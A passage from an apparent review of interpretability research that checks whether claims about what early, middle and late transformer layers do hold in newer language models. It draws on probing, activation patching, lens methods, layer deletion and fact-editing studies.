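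The test is also weak. Li and Subramani counted steering as successful when their own linear probe's prediction changed, without checking whether the model then treated the word as "jumping". Moving a vector towards the average "-ing" vector should change the prediction of a linear probe trained to recognise "-ing", whether or not the model uses that direction.

### The same paper with a broader claim

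An October 2025 version of Li and Subramani's paper, then titled *Echoes of BERT*, drew a much broader conclusion. It reported that the order from syntax to discourse persists in modern models across eight tasks, with part of speech and dependencies first, then entities and semantic roles, then coreference and relations. The April 2026 version makes only the narrower claim about base words and inflection. Li and Subramani published that version in July 2026 at ACL, a major conference on language processing.

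The difference matters because other researchers cite the older version. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) lists *Echoes of BERT* among the work behind an "emergent consensus" that language models reproduce the classic pipeline. A reader who follows that citation now finds the newer, narrower version.

The eight-task result would have been the most direct test of the order that Tenney and colleagues found in BERT. Its authors no longer present it as a finding, so it is weak evidence, and the full order is best treated as untested on new models.

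### Small meanings before larger ones

Bogdan asked where models represent meanings of different sizes. He gave Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, very short texts such as "An apple", covering 300 objects in total. He then trained classifiers on each layer's activations to predict 20 properties, such as whether the object is edible.

To test relations between two things, he used texts such as "An organ and church" and predicted how closely related people had rated the two. Other tests were about whether an object was likely to appear in a scene, or whether an animal would eat a food. The largest unit was an analogy, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken". In the harder version of that test, the false analogies reversed the second pair ("a chicken and an egg"), so each pair still made sense on its own and only comparing the two revealed the mistake.

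He then repeated several of the experiments on the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B:

| Model | What the classifier reads | Layers of the peak | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Properties of one item | 2–7 | 7–25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Relation between two items | 8–12 | 29–43% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Four-item analogy | 10–15 | 36–54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Relations and analogies, first peak | 12–16 | 15–20% |
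| Llama 3.3 70B | Relations and analogies, second peak | 25–33 | 31–41% |

The small model looks like a tidy hierarchy, although relations and analogies overlap and Bogdan calls the difference between them subtle. The large model doesn't look like one, because relations and analogies become readable, fade, and become readable again, most clearly in the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks.

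The first of the two peaks, at layers 12–16, is close to the small model's layer numbers, while the second, at 31–41% of the way up, is close to the small model's relative depths.

None of this tests whether syntax comes before meaning. Bogdan tested some grammatical properties, but he found the results inconclusive and put them in a footnote. Classifiers separated past, present and future tense best at layers 3–5, and correct from incorrect phrases (such as "I are") best at layers 3–4. Those layers fall inside the 2–7 range for the meaning of single items. For another grammatical distinction, simple versus perfect tense, classifiers improved steadily until layer 14 and then stayed at that level. If anything, these results count against separate syntactic and semantic layers.

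Another of his experiments suggests that the layer where information peaks depends partly on how far the information has to travel through the text. He added about 100 words of unchanging filler after the short texts and read the activations at the last filler word. The classifiers could still tell, well above chance, what the opening sentence had been about, but the information now peaked in deeper layers, even though the filler didn't change the question, such as whether a church and an organ are related. Filler placed before the text, which didn't force the information to travel to a later word, had almost no effect, so input length alone can't explain the shift. Slobodkin and colleagues made a similar point about BERT, where longer spans pushed tasks into higher layers.

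In the large model, this buried information became more readable at roughly the depth where the two-item relations dipped. Bogdan speculates that a second hierarchy, concerned with wider context, may start up while the first is finishing, or that the model may use the wider context to revise what it first worked out locally.

The study has one author and covers only two models, both Llama models. The larger one was also trained to follow instructions, so size alone may not have produced the second peak.

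### Sentences that share grammar or meaning

Acevedo and colleagues come closest to testing the rule, because they tracked both grammar and meaning across the layers of the same models. They worked mainly with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and report broadly similar results for Qwen2 7B and Gemma 3 12B.

For syntax, they built about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of word classes but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". For meaning, they paired sentences with paraphrases, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care". They then measured whether sentences that are neighbours in one set have partners that are neighbours in the other. The score is 0 when the two arrangements are unrelated and 1 when the nearest neighbours coincide.

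With the vectors of a sentence's last six tokens joined end to end, the score for shared grammar was above 0.7 at every layer. The score for paraphrases was low in the early layers and high in the middle ones, and it fell clearly only at the last layer. In Gemma, the high scores came at earlier layers and were followed by a dip.

Meaning becomes readable in later layers than grammar here. But it is most readable in the middle layers rather than the top ones, and grammar remains readable alongside it.

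The early grammar score also depends on how syntax is defined. Acevedo and colleagues treat two sentences as sharing syntax if they have the same sequence of word classes, and a model can often tell a word's class from the word alone. They note that sentences with the same sequence can still differ in structure. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the spoon goes with the eating, but in "I liked the twist in the plot", the plot goes with the twist. Although they checked samples and found that this ambiguity was rarely a problem in their data, a model could still score well without working out which words belong together. Recognizing paraphrases is a harder task because they use different words in a different order.

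A further experiment tried to separate the two kinds of information. To capture a sentence's grammar, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same word classes, so that their different meanings would roughly cancel out. To capture its meaning, they averaged its translations into six languages. They then removed the part of the sentence's vector that lay along one of these averages, with the same formula that *Amnesic Probing* used to remove a probe's direction. They tested the remaining vectors in two ways. A linear probe had to name the sequence of word classes, and a search had to place the correct paraphrase among the three closest matches. These are the scores at whichever layer did best:

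| What they removed | Naming the word classes | Finding the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| The sentence's meaning | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| The sentence's grammar | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| An unrelated meaning | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| An unrelated grammar | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Removing grammar almost destroyed the first ability and slightly improved the second. This is good evidence that the two are at least partly separate in the vectors. It doesn't show that they are in different layers, since one layer can hold two kinds of information in different directions.

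The separation is also less clear on the other measure. Removing grammar lowered the neighbour score for paraphrases, especially in the central layers, even though it made the correct paraphrase easier to find. Acevedo and colleagues leave this for further study. They used sentences of at most ten words and did not test how the removals affect the text a model generates.

### Greek word order in the late layers

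Even if grammar stays readable up to the top layer, its form may change between layers. *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically* (Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Greek, where case endings mark who does what, so the verb can move. Greek allows both "Anna saw the dog" and "Saw Anna the dog", with the same meaning. The first order, with the subject before the verb, is the standard or canonical one.

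One study used three Greek-tuned models with the Llama 3.1 8B architecture and a main set of 128 sentences that contrasted two word orders inside a relative clause. Probes could tell the two orders apart from the early layers onward. Their accuracy peaked in the middle layers and fell towards chance near the top layers. Between about layers 5 and 19, a probe trained on one layer usually worked on the others, which suggests that these layers encode word order in a shared format.

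Zacharopoulos and colleagues then trained a probe on layers 20–31 and tested it on the earlier layers. It performed below chance, as if it had learned the distinction backwards. The probes' coefficients also changed sign around layer 22. They interpret this as the late layers converting the unusual order into the standard one.

The late-layer probe labelled 99.3% of the non-standard sentences as standard, but this headline result is weaker evidence of conversion than it seems, because the probe also labelled 98.0% of the standard sentences as standard. Its overall accuracy was 49.3%. A change in the typical size of the activations between early and late layers could produce this result without any conversion.

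The reversed ranking and the change of sign are better evidence, and both appeared again in the other two models and in a larger set of 1,024 sentences. But Zacharopoulos and colleagues gave the probe very little information about each layer, because they reduced the activations for each sentence to four numbers (the mean, the variance and two measures of the shape of the distribution). A reversal in those numbers needn't mean that the model has rewritten the sentence's syntax. The standard order is also the more common one, so the late layers could be responding to frequency. Zacharopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that only an intervention on those layers could settle the question.

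The peak in the middle layers is easier to accept, and it matches where Jawahar and colleagues found syntax in BERT. It differs from the popular claim that syntax is in the early layers.

### Models, tasks or probes

These studies disagree about whether information about grammar persists to the top layers, and about whether information about meaning peaks near the bottom or in the middle. Differences between the models are probably not the main reason. Li and Subramani used the same tasks and probes on models that vary widely in design and training, and in English every model family had the same basic profile across layers. Acevedo and colleagues found similar curves in three models of very different sizes.

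The details do vary between models. Bogdan's two Llama models had different numbers of peaks in the same experiments, and Gemma's meaning curve had its own dip. *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, which compares several models on 16 task categories, also reports a late drop in accuracy only in Mistral 7B.

The choice of task explains more. "Meaning" can refer to whether an apple is edible, which peaked at layers 2–7 in Bogdan's small model, or to what a whole sentence says, which peaked in the central layers of DeepSeek-V3. "Syntax" can refer to an ending visible on a single word or to the order of words in a clause. A researcher could therefore find syntax before meaning, or the two together, depending on the examples chosen.

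Results also depend on the probe. When Acevedo and colleagues averaged a sentence's token vectors instead of concatenating them, the grammar score fell at all layers and the paraphrase score rose, because averaging discards word order. A similar difference in method may explain why grammar lasted in their study but faded in the Greek one, which kept four numbers rather than whole vectors.

Even routine preprocessing can change the order of the results. *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models* normally rescales the activations before training its probes. With raw activations, the ranking of the 16 categories had a correlation of only 0.287 with the original ranking, so the paper compares only broad early, middle and late phases. Published task orders that rest on gaps of a layer or two should probably also be compared only by broad phase.

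The claims "syntax early" and "meaning late" hold only partly in newer models. Simple grammatical information can be read from the first layers, but also from later ones, and Greek word order was clearest in the middle layers. "Meaning late" holds for whole sentences if "late" means later than the first layers, but it fails for the properties of single words.

No one has tested whether newer models use syntax before they use meaning. A test would have to change a sentence's structure and its meaning separately, patch the activations at each layer, and compare the layers at which each change affects what the model writes.

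## Do the first layers assemble words and the last layers settle the next token?

We have better evidence about the first and last layers than probes can give, because researchers have deleted layers, changed their order and copied activations from one run to another, then checked what the model did. These experiments support well the claim that the first layers assemble words. The last layers settle the next token less reliably, since they sometimes reverse a prediction instead.

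### How "po" and "or" become "poor"

Researchers call the joining of word pieces detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to Elhage and colleagues, who in 2022 found neurons that respond to "Libertarian", which their model received as "Libert" and "arian". *From Tokens to Words* (2024) showed that the vector at the last piece of a split word comes to resemble the model's vector for the same word as a single token. This also happened with misspelled words.

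*Inside the LLM Word Factory* identified which components join the pieces of a word in Llama 2 7B, a 32-layer model. The study took English words that the model normally receives as one token, such as "poor", and split them into two, "po" and "or". In a decoder, only the position of "or" has access to both pieces, so the study compared the vector at that position near the top of the stack with the vector for the intact word. It used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity was 0.91 between "po" + "or" and "poor", but only 0.48 between "err" + "or" and "error".

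This score is also related to the model's next-token predictions. In the fifth of split words with the highest similarity, the model's top prediction matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. When "advanced" was split into "advance" + "d", the model's predicted continuations included "raft", apparently because it processed the "d" as the start of a new word.

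The next step was activation patching on pairs of split words that share one piece:

1. "po" + "or" and "err" + "or" share the last piece, so any difference at "or" must come from the earlier piece, and only attention can bring it over. Copying the output of the second layer's attention block from the "poor" run into the "error" run made the final vector look much more like "poor". Over 6,409 such pairs, this one patch closed 53% of the gap between failure and success, more than patching any other single component.
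2. "fo" + "lder" and "fo" + "od" share the first piece, so attention copies over nearly the same information in both runs. Patching attention closed only 1% of the gap here. Patching the output of the second layer's feed-forward block closed 53%.

Attention carries a weak signal about a word's first piece to the position of its last piece, where the feed-forward block combines it with the piece already there. The signal comes mostly from three heads and is fairly specific to split words. Patching closed 50.8% of the gap for split words, while a comparable patch closed 6.2% for ordinary word pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat".

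Layers other than the second also help assemble words. When the second layer's feed-forward output was set to zero, the similarity for successful words fell from 0.95 to 0.78, still well above the level of a failed word. Words split into more pieces also need more layers. Two-piece words were mostly complete after the third layer and six-piece words after the seventh, with the middle pieces relaying information about the first.

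The same two steps appeared in all twelve models tested, from eight families, but took different numbers of layers. Most current models use rotary position encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens. The rotary models closed 80% of the gap within 1 to 5 layers. Models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position, as GPT-2 does, needed 5 to 10. BLOOM, which uses a third scheme, fell in between. Size, depth and training data did not explain the difference. Estimates of how many layers word assembly takes, if based on models built like GPT-2, would therefore be too high for most newer models.

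These findings cover only English words that are also single tokens in the model's vocabulary, because the method needs the single-token version for comparison. It can't test rare words and names, which have no such version and depend most on detokenization.

### Deleting and rearranging layers

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, without retraining them. Deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model, leaving its probability spread over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. Both changes did little damage in the middle layers, and swapping hurt less than deleting. They report that models kept 72–95% of their original top-choice accuracy, but that range can't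 include the results for the first layer.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, made larger changes, mainly to Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. They ran the first and last few layers as usual and altered a block of layers between them, varying the size of the block. From least to most harmful, the main changes to Llama 2 were:

| Change to the middle layers | Effect on benchmark scores |
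|---|---|
| Run them in random order | Gradual decline |
| Run them in reverse order | Gradual decline, somewhat steeper |
| Run them all on the same input and average the results | Steeper again |
| Skip them | Steeper than any of the above |
| Replace each one with a copy of the centre layer | Fast decline to the level of guessing |

The last row shows that the middle layers don't all do the same thing, which could otherwise have explained the results in the other rows. If they did, replacing them with copies of one middle layer should have worked. Sun and colleagues conclude that these layers perform different functions but share a format, so each can use the others' output.

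Under most of the changes, scores fell furthest on grade-school math problems (the GSM8K benchmark) and science exam questions (ARC). When the middle layers ran in parallel, scores declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. In one example, the altered model correctly set up the multiplication for three pairs of shorts at $16.50 each, but gave the answer as 50.50 instead of 49.50. Choosing a sensible ending for an everyday story depended less on the order of the layers.

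Sun and colleagues also measured how similar activations are between layers. In Llama 2 13B, the first layer was distinct, the next three formed a group, nearly all the rest formed another, and the final one or two were distinct from the rest. In Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, the distinct group at the top was always a single layer. If that holds in other models, the top group doesn't grow with the number of layers, and it should be described as "the last layer" rather than "the last 10% of layers".

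The pattern was nearly the same in Mistral 7B, whose design is close to Llama 2's. Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in order.

### Four stages of inference

Lad and colleagues used their results, together with other measurements on 16 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, to propose four stages:

| Stage | Where | What they think happens | Main evidence |
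|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First few layers | Nearby tokens merge into words and names | Deleting the first layer is catastrophic; early heads attend mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | The model builds features such as which sense of "bank" applies | Probes for word sense peak here, while the logit lens shows no confident prediction |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Many neurons together turn the features into likely next tokens | Neurons that raise the scores of particular tokens become common, peaking at about 85% of the depth |
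| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | The model removes unlikely candidates | Neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber the others |

This study's evidence for the first stage is weaker than the evidence from patching split words. Deleting the first layer would ruin a model whatever that layer did, because every later layer depends on its output. Lad and colleagues treat the first layer as an extension of the token lookup and think words are joined just after it. That fits the result in Llama 2, where patching the first layer's components at a split word's last piece did not change which word emerged.

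They identified the neurons of the last two stages from the model's weights, by checking which vocabulary scores each neuron's output would raise or lower. This shows what a neuron could do to the output, but is weaker evidence of what it does on a given text. An experiment in which they ran a block of five layers twice gives some further support. Repeating a block from the upper half made the final prediction more confident, and repeating one at 80–90% of the depth improved some benchmark scores.

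Lad and colleagues call the stages a hypothesis and warn that the boundaries are approximate and that several stages may share a layer. The model families also differ a lot in detail. The strongest Phi models had 5 to 8 times GPT-2's density of these neurons.

### When does the prediction appear?

The idea that late layers refine a prediction already present came largely from the logit lens. *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 post by the blogger nostalgebraist, introduced the method and reported that GPT-2's middle layers already gave sensible next-token predictions, which moved fairly steadily towards the final answer. Barez and colleagues give a typical case from a twelve-layer model given the sequence A B C A B. The token C enters the top 20 candidates at layer 6, then climbs, reaching first place only at the last layer.

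How well the method worked depended on the model. A year later nostalgebraist found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo, an open model family designed along the lines of GPT-3. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reported further failures in BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In more than half of each model's layers, the top "prediction" was often just the input token. Taken at face value, this would mean that BLOOM hardly starts predicting until its later layers.

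The logit lens can systematically favour some tokens even when its readings look plausible. In GPT-Neo 2.7B, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's real ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. For comparison, the average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models in the study differed by 0.0068 bits.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in the same paper, produced readable predictions from GPT-Neo at layers well before layer 21, where the logit lens began to work. Across models of up to 20 billion parameters, predictions tended to approach the final one smoothly from layer to layer. So a model sometimes appears to settle on a prediction in its last few layers only because the logit lens starts working there.

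This makes some recent results hard to interpret. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) used the logit lens on a 28-layer model that had been instructed not to use a certain word. The word's probability stayed near zero for the first 22 layers and then rose sharply. The late start may be an artefact of the lens, but the readings after it are harder to attribute to the lens because they come from so near the output. The probability peaked around layer 25 and then fell when the model followed the instruction, and kept rising when it didn't. In the successful cases, the last layers did more than refine a prediction, since they removed a candidate whose probability had been rising.

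*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. At Pythia's first layer, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with about a third at the output. Later layers replaced 60–80% of these early predictions. The paper describes this as guessing first and refining afterwards.

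These guesses may come from the tuned lens rather than the model. The lens is trained to match the model's final output using only what a layer contains, and if a layer contains little useful information, the lens's best prediction is a common word like "the". Gupta and colleagues ran checks on the lens and believe the result reflects how much information the early layers hold. That may be right, but a layer can hold little information about the next token without predicting "the".

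Their patching experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't use a lens. They asked Pythia 6.9B whether a text was positive or negative, and copied the vector at the answer position into a run on a multiple-choice question. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still output a letter from A to D. At a later layer, it output "positive" or "negative" instead. The tuned lens showed the change at about the same depth. By then the model had settled on the type of answer, but often not on the specific answer. On the sentiment task, its leading candidate was "positive" on average until the last layer.

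*The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the answer is settled at a single layer in each of four instruction-tuned models, from the Mistral, Llama, Granite and Qwen families. It defines this layer as the one where the eventual answer's average rank improves most. But some layer must show the largest improvement even if the rank improves gradually, so finding one in all four models doesn't show that the answer is settled in one step in any of them.

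The layer at which an answer settles also seems to be a weak indicator of how reliable the answer is. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) found that wrong answers tended to settle slightly later than right ones across five Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models, but 80% of the correlations were below 0.3.

Even in GPT-2 small, most of the improvement in predictions comes before the last layer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that each early layer raises the share of correct top predictions by 1–2 percentage points, and each of the eighth to tenth layers raises it by 5–6. Both lenses show the same phases. The feed-forward block of the twelfth and last layer has a structure found in no other layer. The paper predicts that deeper models will have the same structure in their last layer, but does not test this.

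### A role for punctuation that stayed in GPT-2

Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Punctuations and Predicates in Language Models*, compared how GPT-2 small, DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Gemma 2 2B gather information to answer a question. They trained each model to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" with "true", "false" or "unknown". Then, one layer at a time, they set the vectors at the full stops and the question mark to zero to test whether punctuation was necessary at that layer, and set all the other vectors to zero to test whether it was sufficient.

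Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient in 5 of 12 layers in GPT-2, 1 of 24 in DeepSeek-Coder, and none in Gemma 2. In its last five layers, GPT-2 could answer from the punctuation alone, as if it had stored a summary of the text there. A researcher who looked only at GPT-2 might well have proposed a general rule that models store a summary of each sentence at its full stop and answer from that summary.

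Patching results were similar to the earlier ones for GPT-2 and Gemma but less clear for DeepSeek-Coder. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the vector at the first full stop with one from another text and tested whether the model answered as if it had read the other sentence. In GPT-2, this worked best at one fairly early layer. In DeepSeek-Coder, it worked about 60% of the time at one early layer and about 20% of the time at the layers around it. In Gemma, it had almost no effect. DeepSeek-Coder may therefore store some of a sentence's content at its full stop without depending on that copy.

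The comparison has serious confounds. Chauhan and colleagues retrained all of GPT-2's weights but used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, for the other two models. Full retraining on one narrow task could have created GPT-2's reliance on punctuation. The other models are also at least ten times larger and accept much longer texts. With only one model per family, the comparison can't separate these possible causes. Chauhan and colleagues call their explanations speculative.

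Zeroing is also a crude intervention. In GPT-2, with the full stops zeroed and the question mark kept, accuracy was high when few other tokens remained and fell as more were restored. Restoring real information shouldn't lower accuracy, so some of these results probably reflect the unusual state zeroing put the model in. Still, the role found in GPT-2 did not appear in the same form in two newer models under the same test.

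### How much follows from the design

Part of the rule would hold for almost any working transformer. The token lookup gives "or" the same vector in "poor" and "error", so the model can't treat the two occurrences differently until an attention block brings in information from the earlier token. The output matrix acts directly on the last layer's output, so that output must already be in the right format.

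The design also explains part of the sensitivity to deletion. Damage to the first layer passes through every layer above it. In *The Hydra Effect*, later layers made up for the losses, but the last layer has none after it to do so. We should therefore expect the first and last layers to look important in deletion experiments even if their functions were ordinary.

However, the design doesn't determine how many layers each job takes. A transformer with 32 layers could join word pieces gradually over the first 20, but Llama 2 does most of this in the first three. The design also doesn't require a prediction to become readable well before the last layer. Researchers had to run experiments on trained models to find out how early each of these happens.

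Small design choices can also change what the first and last layers look like. Some models, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, use one matrix for both the token lookup and the output, while DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 use two, according to *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026). *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that sharing the matrix made early layers harder to read with a lens in two versions of OLMo 1B, though one might expect the opposite. The tuned lens's reading at the input was about 9.2 bits from the final prediction with a shared matrix and 7.0 bits with separate matrices. A difference between two models' early layers may therefore come from this choice alone.

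The claims about the first and last layers are probably the best supported of the common generalizations, though partly because they are so easy to satisfy. The claim that the first layers assemble words held in new models for English words that also exist as single tokens, with causal evidence from eight model families. The claim that the last layers settle the next token held up less well. The last layer or two differ from the rest in most models tested, and predictions become more settled towards the end, but much of the progress comes earlier, and late layers may still choose between answers or drop the leading one.

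## Are facts stored in the feed-forward blocks of the middle layers?

A model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" has to get the city from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. Such facts are commonly said to be stored in the feed-forward blocks of the model's middle layers. This is a claim about both the type of component and its position. The evidence for both parts came largely from GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters.

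In newer models, feed-forward blocks still play a large part in recalling facts, although attention seems to contribute more in Alibaba's Qwen models. The claim about middle layers is less accurate, because the layers involved are usually below the middle of the stack. A single fact can also depend on several layers.

### Keys and values

The idea of feed-forward blocks as a memory comes largely from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out some constants, they write the block as two matrices, K and V, with a nonlinear function f in between:

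```
FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ
```

Each row kᵢ of the first matrix acts as a key, and the corresponding row vᵢ of the second acts as its value. The dot product x · kᵢ measures how well the current vector x matches the key. The block then adds up the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match well.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" studied one 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys per layer. For each of 160 sampled keys, graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 training passages that activated the key most. They found at least one pattern for every key. One key in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer to text about television shows. Patterns in the wording dominated layers 1–9, and patterns in the topic or meaning dominated layers 10–16.

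These are patterns in text, and none of the published examples is a fact like the location of the Space Needle. A single key also usually didn't determine a block's output. A typical input activated 10–50% of the keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the block's top token differed from the top token of every individual value. If such a block stores a fact, it probably does so across many key-value pairs. The more meaningful patterns were also in this model's upper layers, so the claim about the middle layers must have come from elsewhere.

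### Tracing one fact

It came from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that damages the prompt with noise instead of using a second prompt. For the Space Needle, it works like this:

1. Run the prompt normally, save all the activations, and record the probability of "Seattle".
2. Run it again with random noise added to the token vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle". The model can no longer tell which landmark the sentence is about, so the probability falls.
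3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activation at one token and one layer. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Subtract the probability in step 2 from the probability in step 3. The difference is the effect of that one activation.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives a very similar example, in which "Seattle" had a probability of 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 in the noisy one. If restoring one activation raised the probability to 0.462, that activation would have recovered half of the probability lost to the noise.

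Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points at layer 15. Restoring feed-forward outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. A second group of important activations, where attention mattered more, appeared in the top layers at the last token of the prompt, as expected, since the model predicts the answer from that position.

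They also restored the stream at one layer while holding the later feed-forward outputs at their noisy values. Restoring the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring higher layers still did. Holding attention at its noisy values had no comparable effect. This is better evidence than the restoration alone because it shows that the feed-forward blocks between those layers must process the subject for the model to recover the answer.

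From these results they proposed that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers take in a subject and output its properties, and that attention in higher layers copies those properties to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle blocks could store a given fact equally well.

However, layer 15 of 48 is only 31% of the way up. The method also can't identify exact layers, because researchers restore the feed-forward outputs of several neighbouring layers at once, since restoring only one has little effect.

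### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues then tested their hypothesis by changing the weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing or ROME, alters the second matrix of one feed-forward block, W, so that the key for a subject returns a new value. To move the Space Needle to Paris, they take the block's internal activation at the end of "Space Needle", averaged over several contexts, as the key k\*. They then search for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", and change the matrix:

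```
W_new = W + Λ (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ
Λ     = (v* − W k*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀ k*)
```

The formula uses C, a summary of the keys the block receives from ordinary text, to disturb other stored associations as little as possible. Multiplying W_new by k\* gives exactly v\*.

Meng and colleagues tested this edit on 7,500 false statements in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects, which the edit should leave alone, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before. Edits at layer 18, close to the layers that tracing had identified, carried over best to rephrased prompts. They took this agreement as confirmation that the blocks store the facts.

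### Attention extracts the answer

A year later, *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) described more fully how the same two models recall facts. Given "Beats Music is owned by", the model first adds a lot of information related to the company to the vector at the last token of "Beats Music". Information about the relation, "is owned by", then moves to the last position in the prompt. Finally, attention there extracts "Apple" from the subject's enriched vector.

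For the first step, the study read the subject's vector with the logit lens and counted how many of the top 50 tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel" and "Stark". The share of related tokens approached 50% in the higher layers. Setting the feed-forward outputs of ten consecutive early layers to zero cut this share by about 88%, while setting the attention outputs to zero cut it by less than 30%.

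For the last step, they blocked attention from the final position to the subject. Doing this in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. They also looked at what each block added at the final position. The answer was the top token of at least one attention output in 68.2% of prompts, and of at least one feed-forward output in 31.3%.

Attention did more than copy a ready answer, since just before extraction the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average among the tokens readable from the subject's vector. In 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the study also found an attention head whose own weights linked the subject to the answer. The method for reading those weights is approximate, but the result suggests that attention stores some of the associations. The study also emphasised the feed-forward contribution of the lower blocks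 rather than the middle ones.

### Tracing barely predicts where to edit

If tracing shows where a model stores a fact, editing that layer should be a good way to change the fact. Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts. Hase and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, at nine layers, for 652 facts that GPT-J recalled correctly. At layer 6, where ROME usually edits this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero.

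In a statistical model predicting the success of an edit, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance, the tracing effect explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Someone who already knows which layer generally works best therefore learns almost nothing more about whether an edit will succeed by tracing the particular fact.

One weakness is that ROME nearly always worked. Its average score was above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little with other measures of success, other editing methods, a second dataset and GPT-2 XL. Even when they designed an edit to resemble tracing as closely as possible, by training the model to give the true answer when noise was added to the subject, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance.

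A defender of tracing can reply, as Hase and colleagues do themselves, that locating and editing are different questions. Tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact while the model runs, whereas editing shows where a change to the weights best alters the answer. A change in one layer may override what other layers contribute. The reply is convincing, but it weakens the original claim. ROME could insert false facts at layers where tracing found little, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model had stored the true fact there. This removes much of the support Meng and colleagues drew from editing, and the support from tracing concerns activations rather than stored weights.

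### Facts or patterns of words

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, questioned whether feed-forward blocks store knowledge at all. Among other claims, they challenged one by Dai and colleagues (2022) that a fact can be traced to two to five "knowledge neurons". In BERT, those neurons were mostly in the topmost layers, which fits poorly with the generalization that facts are stored in the middle layers.

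Niu and colleagues used the same search on grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made other plural words such as "several" less likely, but it also made "scattered" less likely, which isn't a plural form but occurs more often with plural nouns. The neuron therefore seems to track which words appear together. The grammar neurons were in the same top layers as the fact neurons, which also counts against the "syntax early" generalization in BERT.

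Changing these neurons shifted probabilities but flipped at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite success rates between 1.66% and 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset.

ROME changes answers far more reliably, but a change may not carry over to other wordings of the same fact. After an edit to replace Ottawa with Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still described Ottawa as Canada's capital. After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. Niu and colleagues conclude that feed-forward blocks store patterns of token expression, and that it is misleading to call these patterns knowledge.

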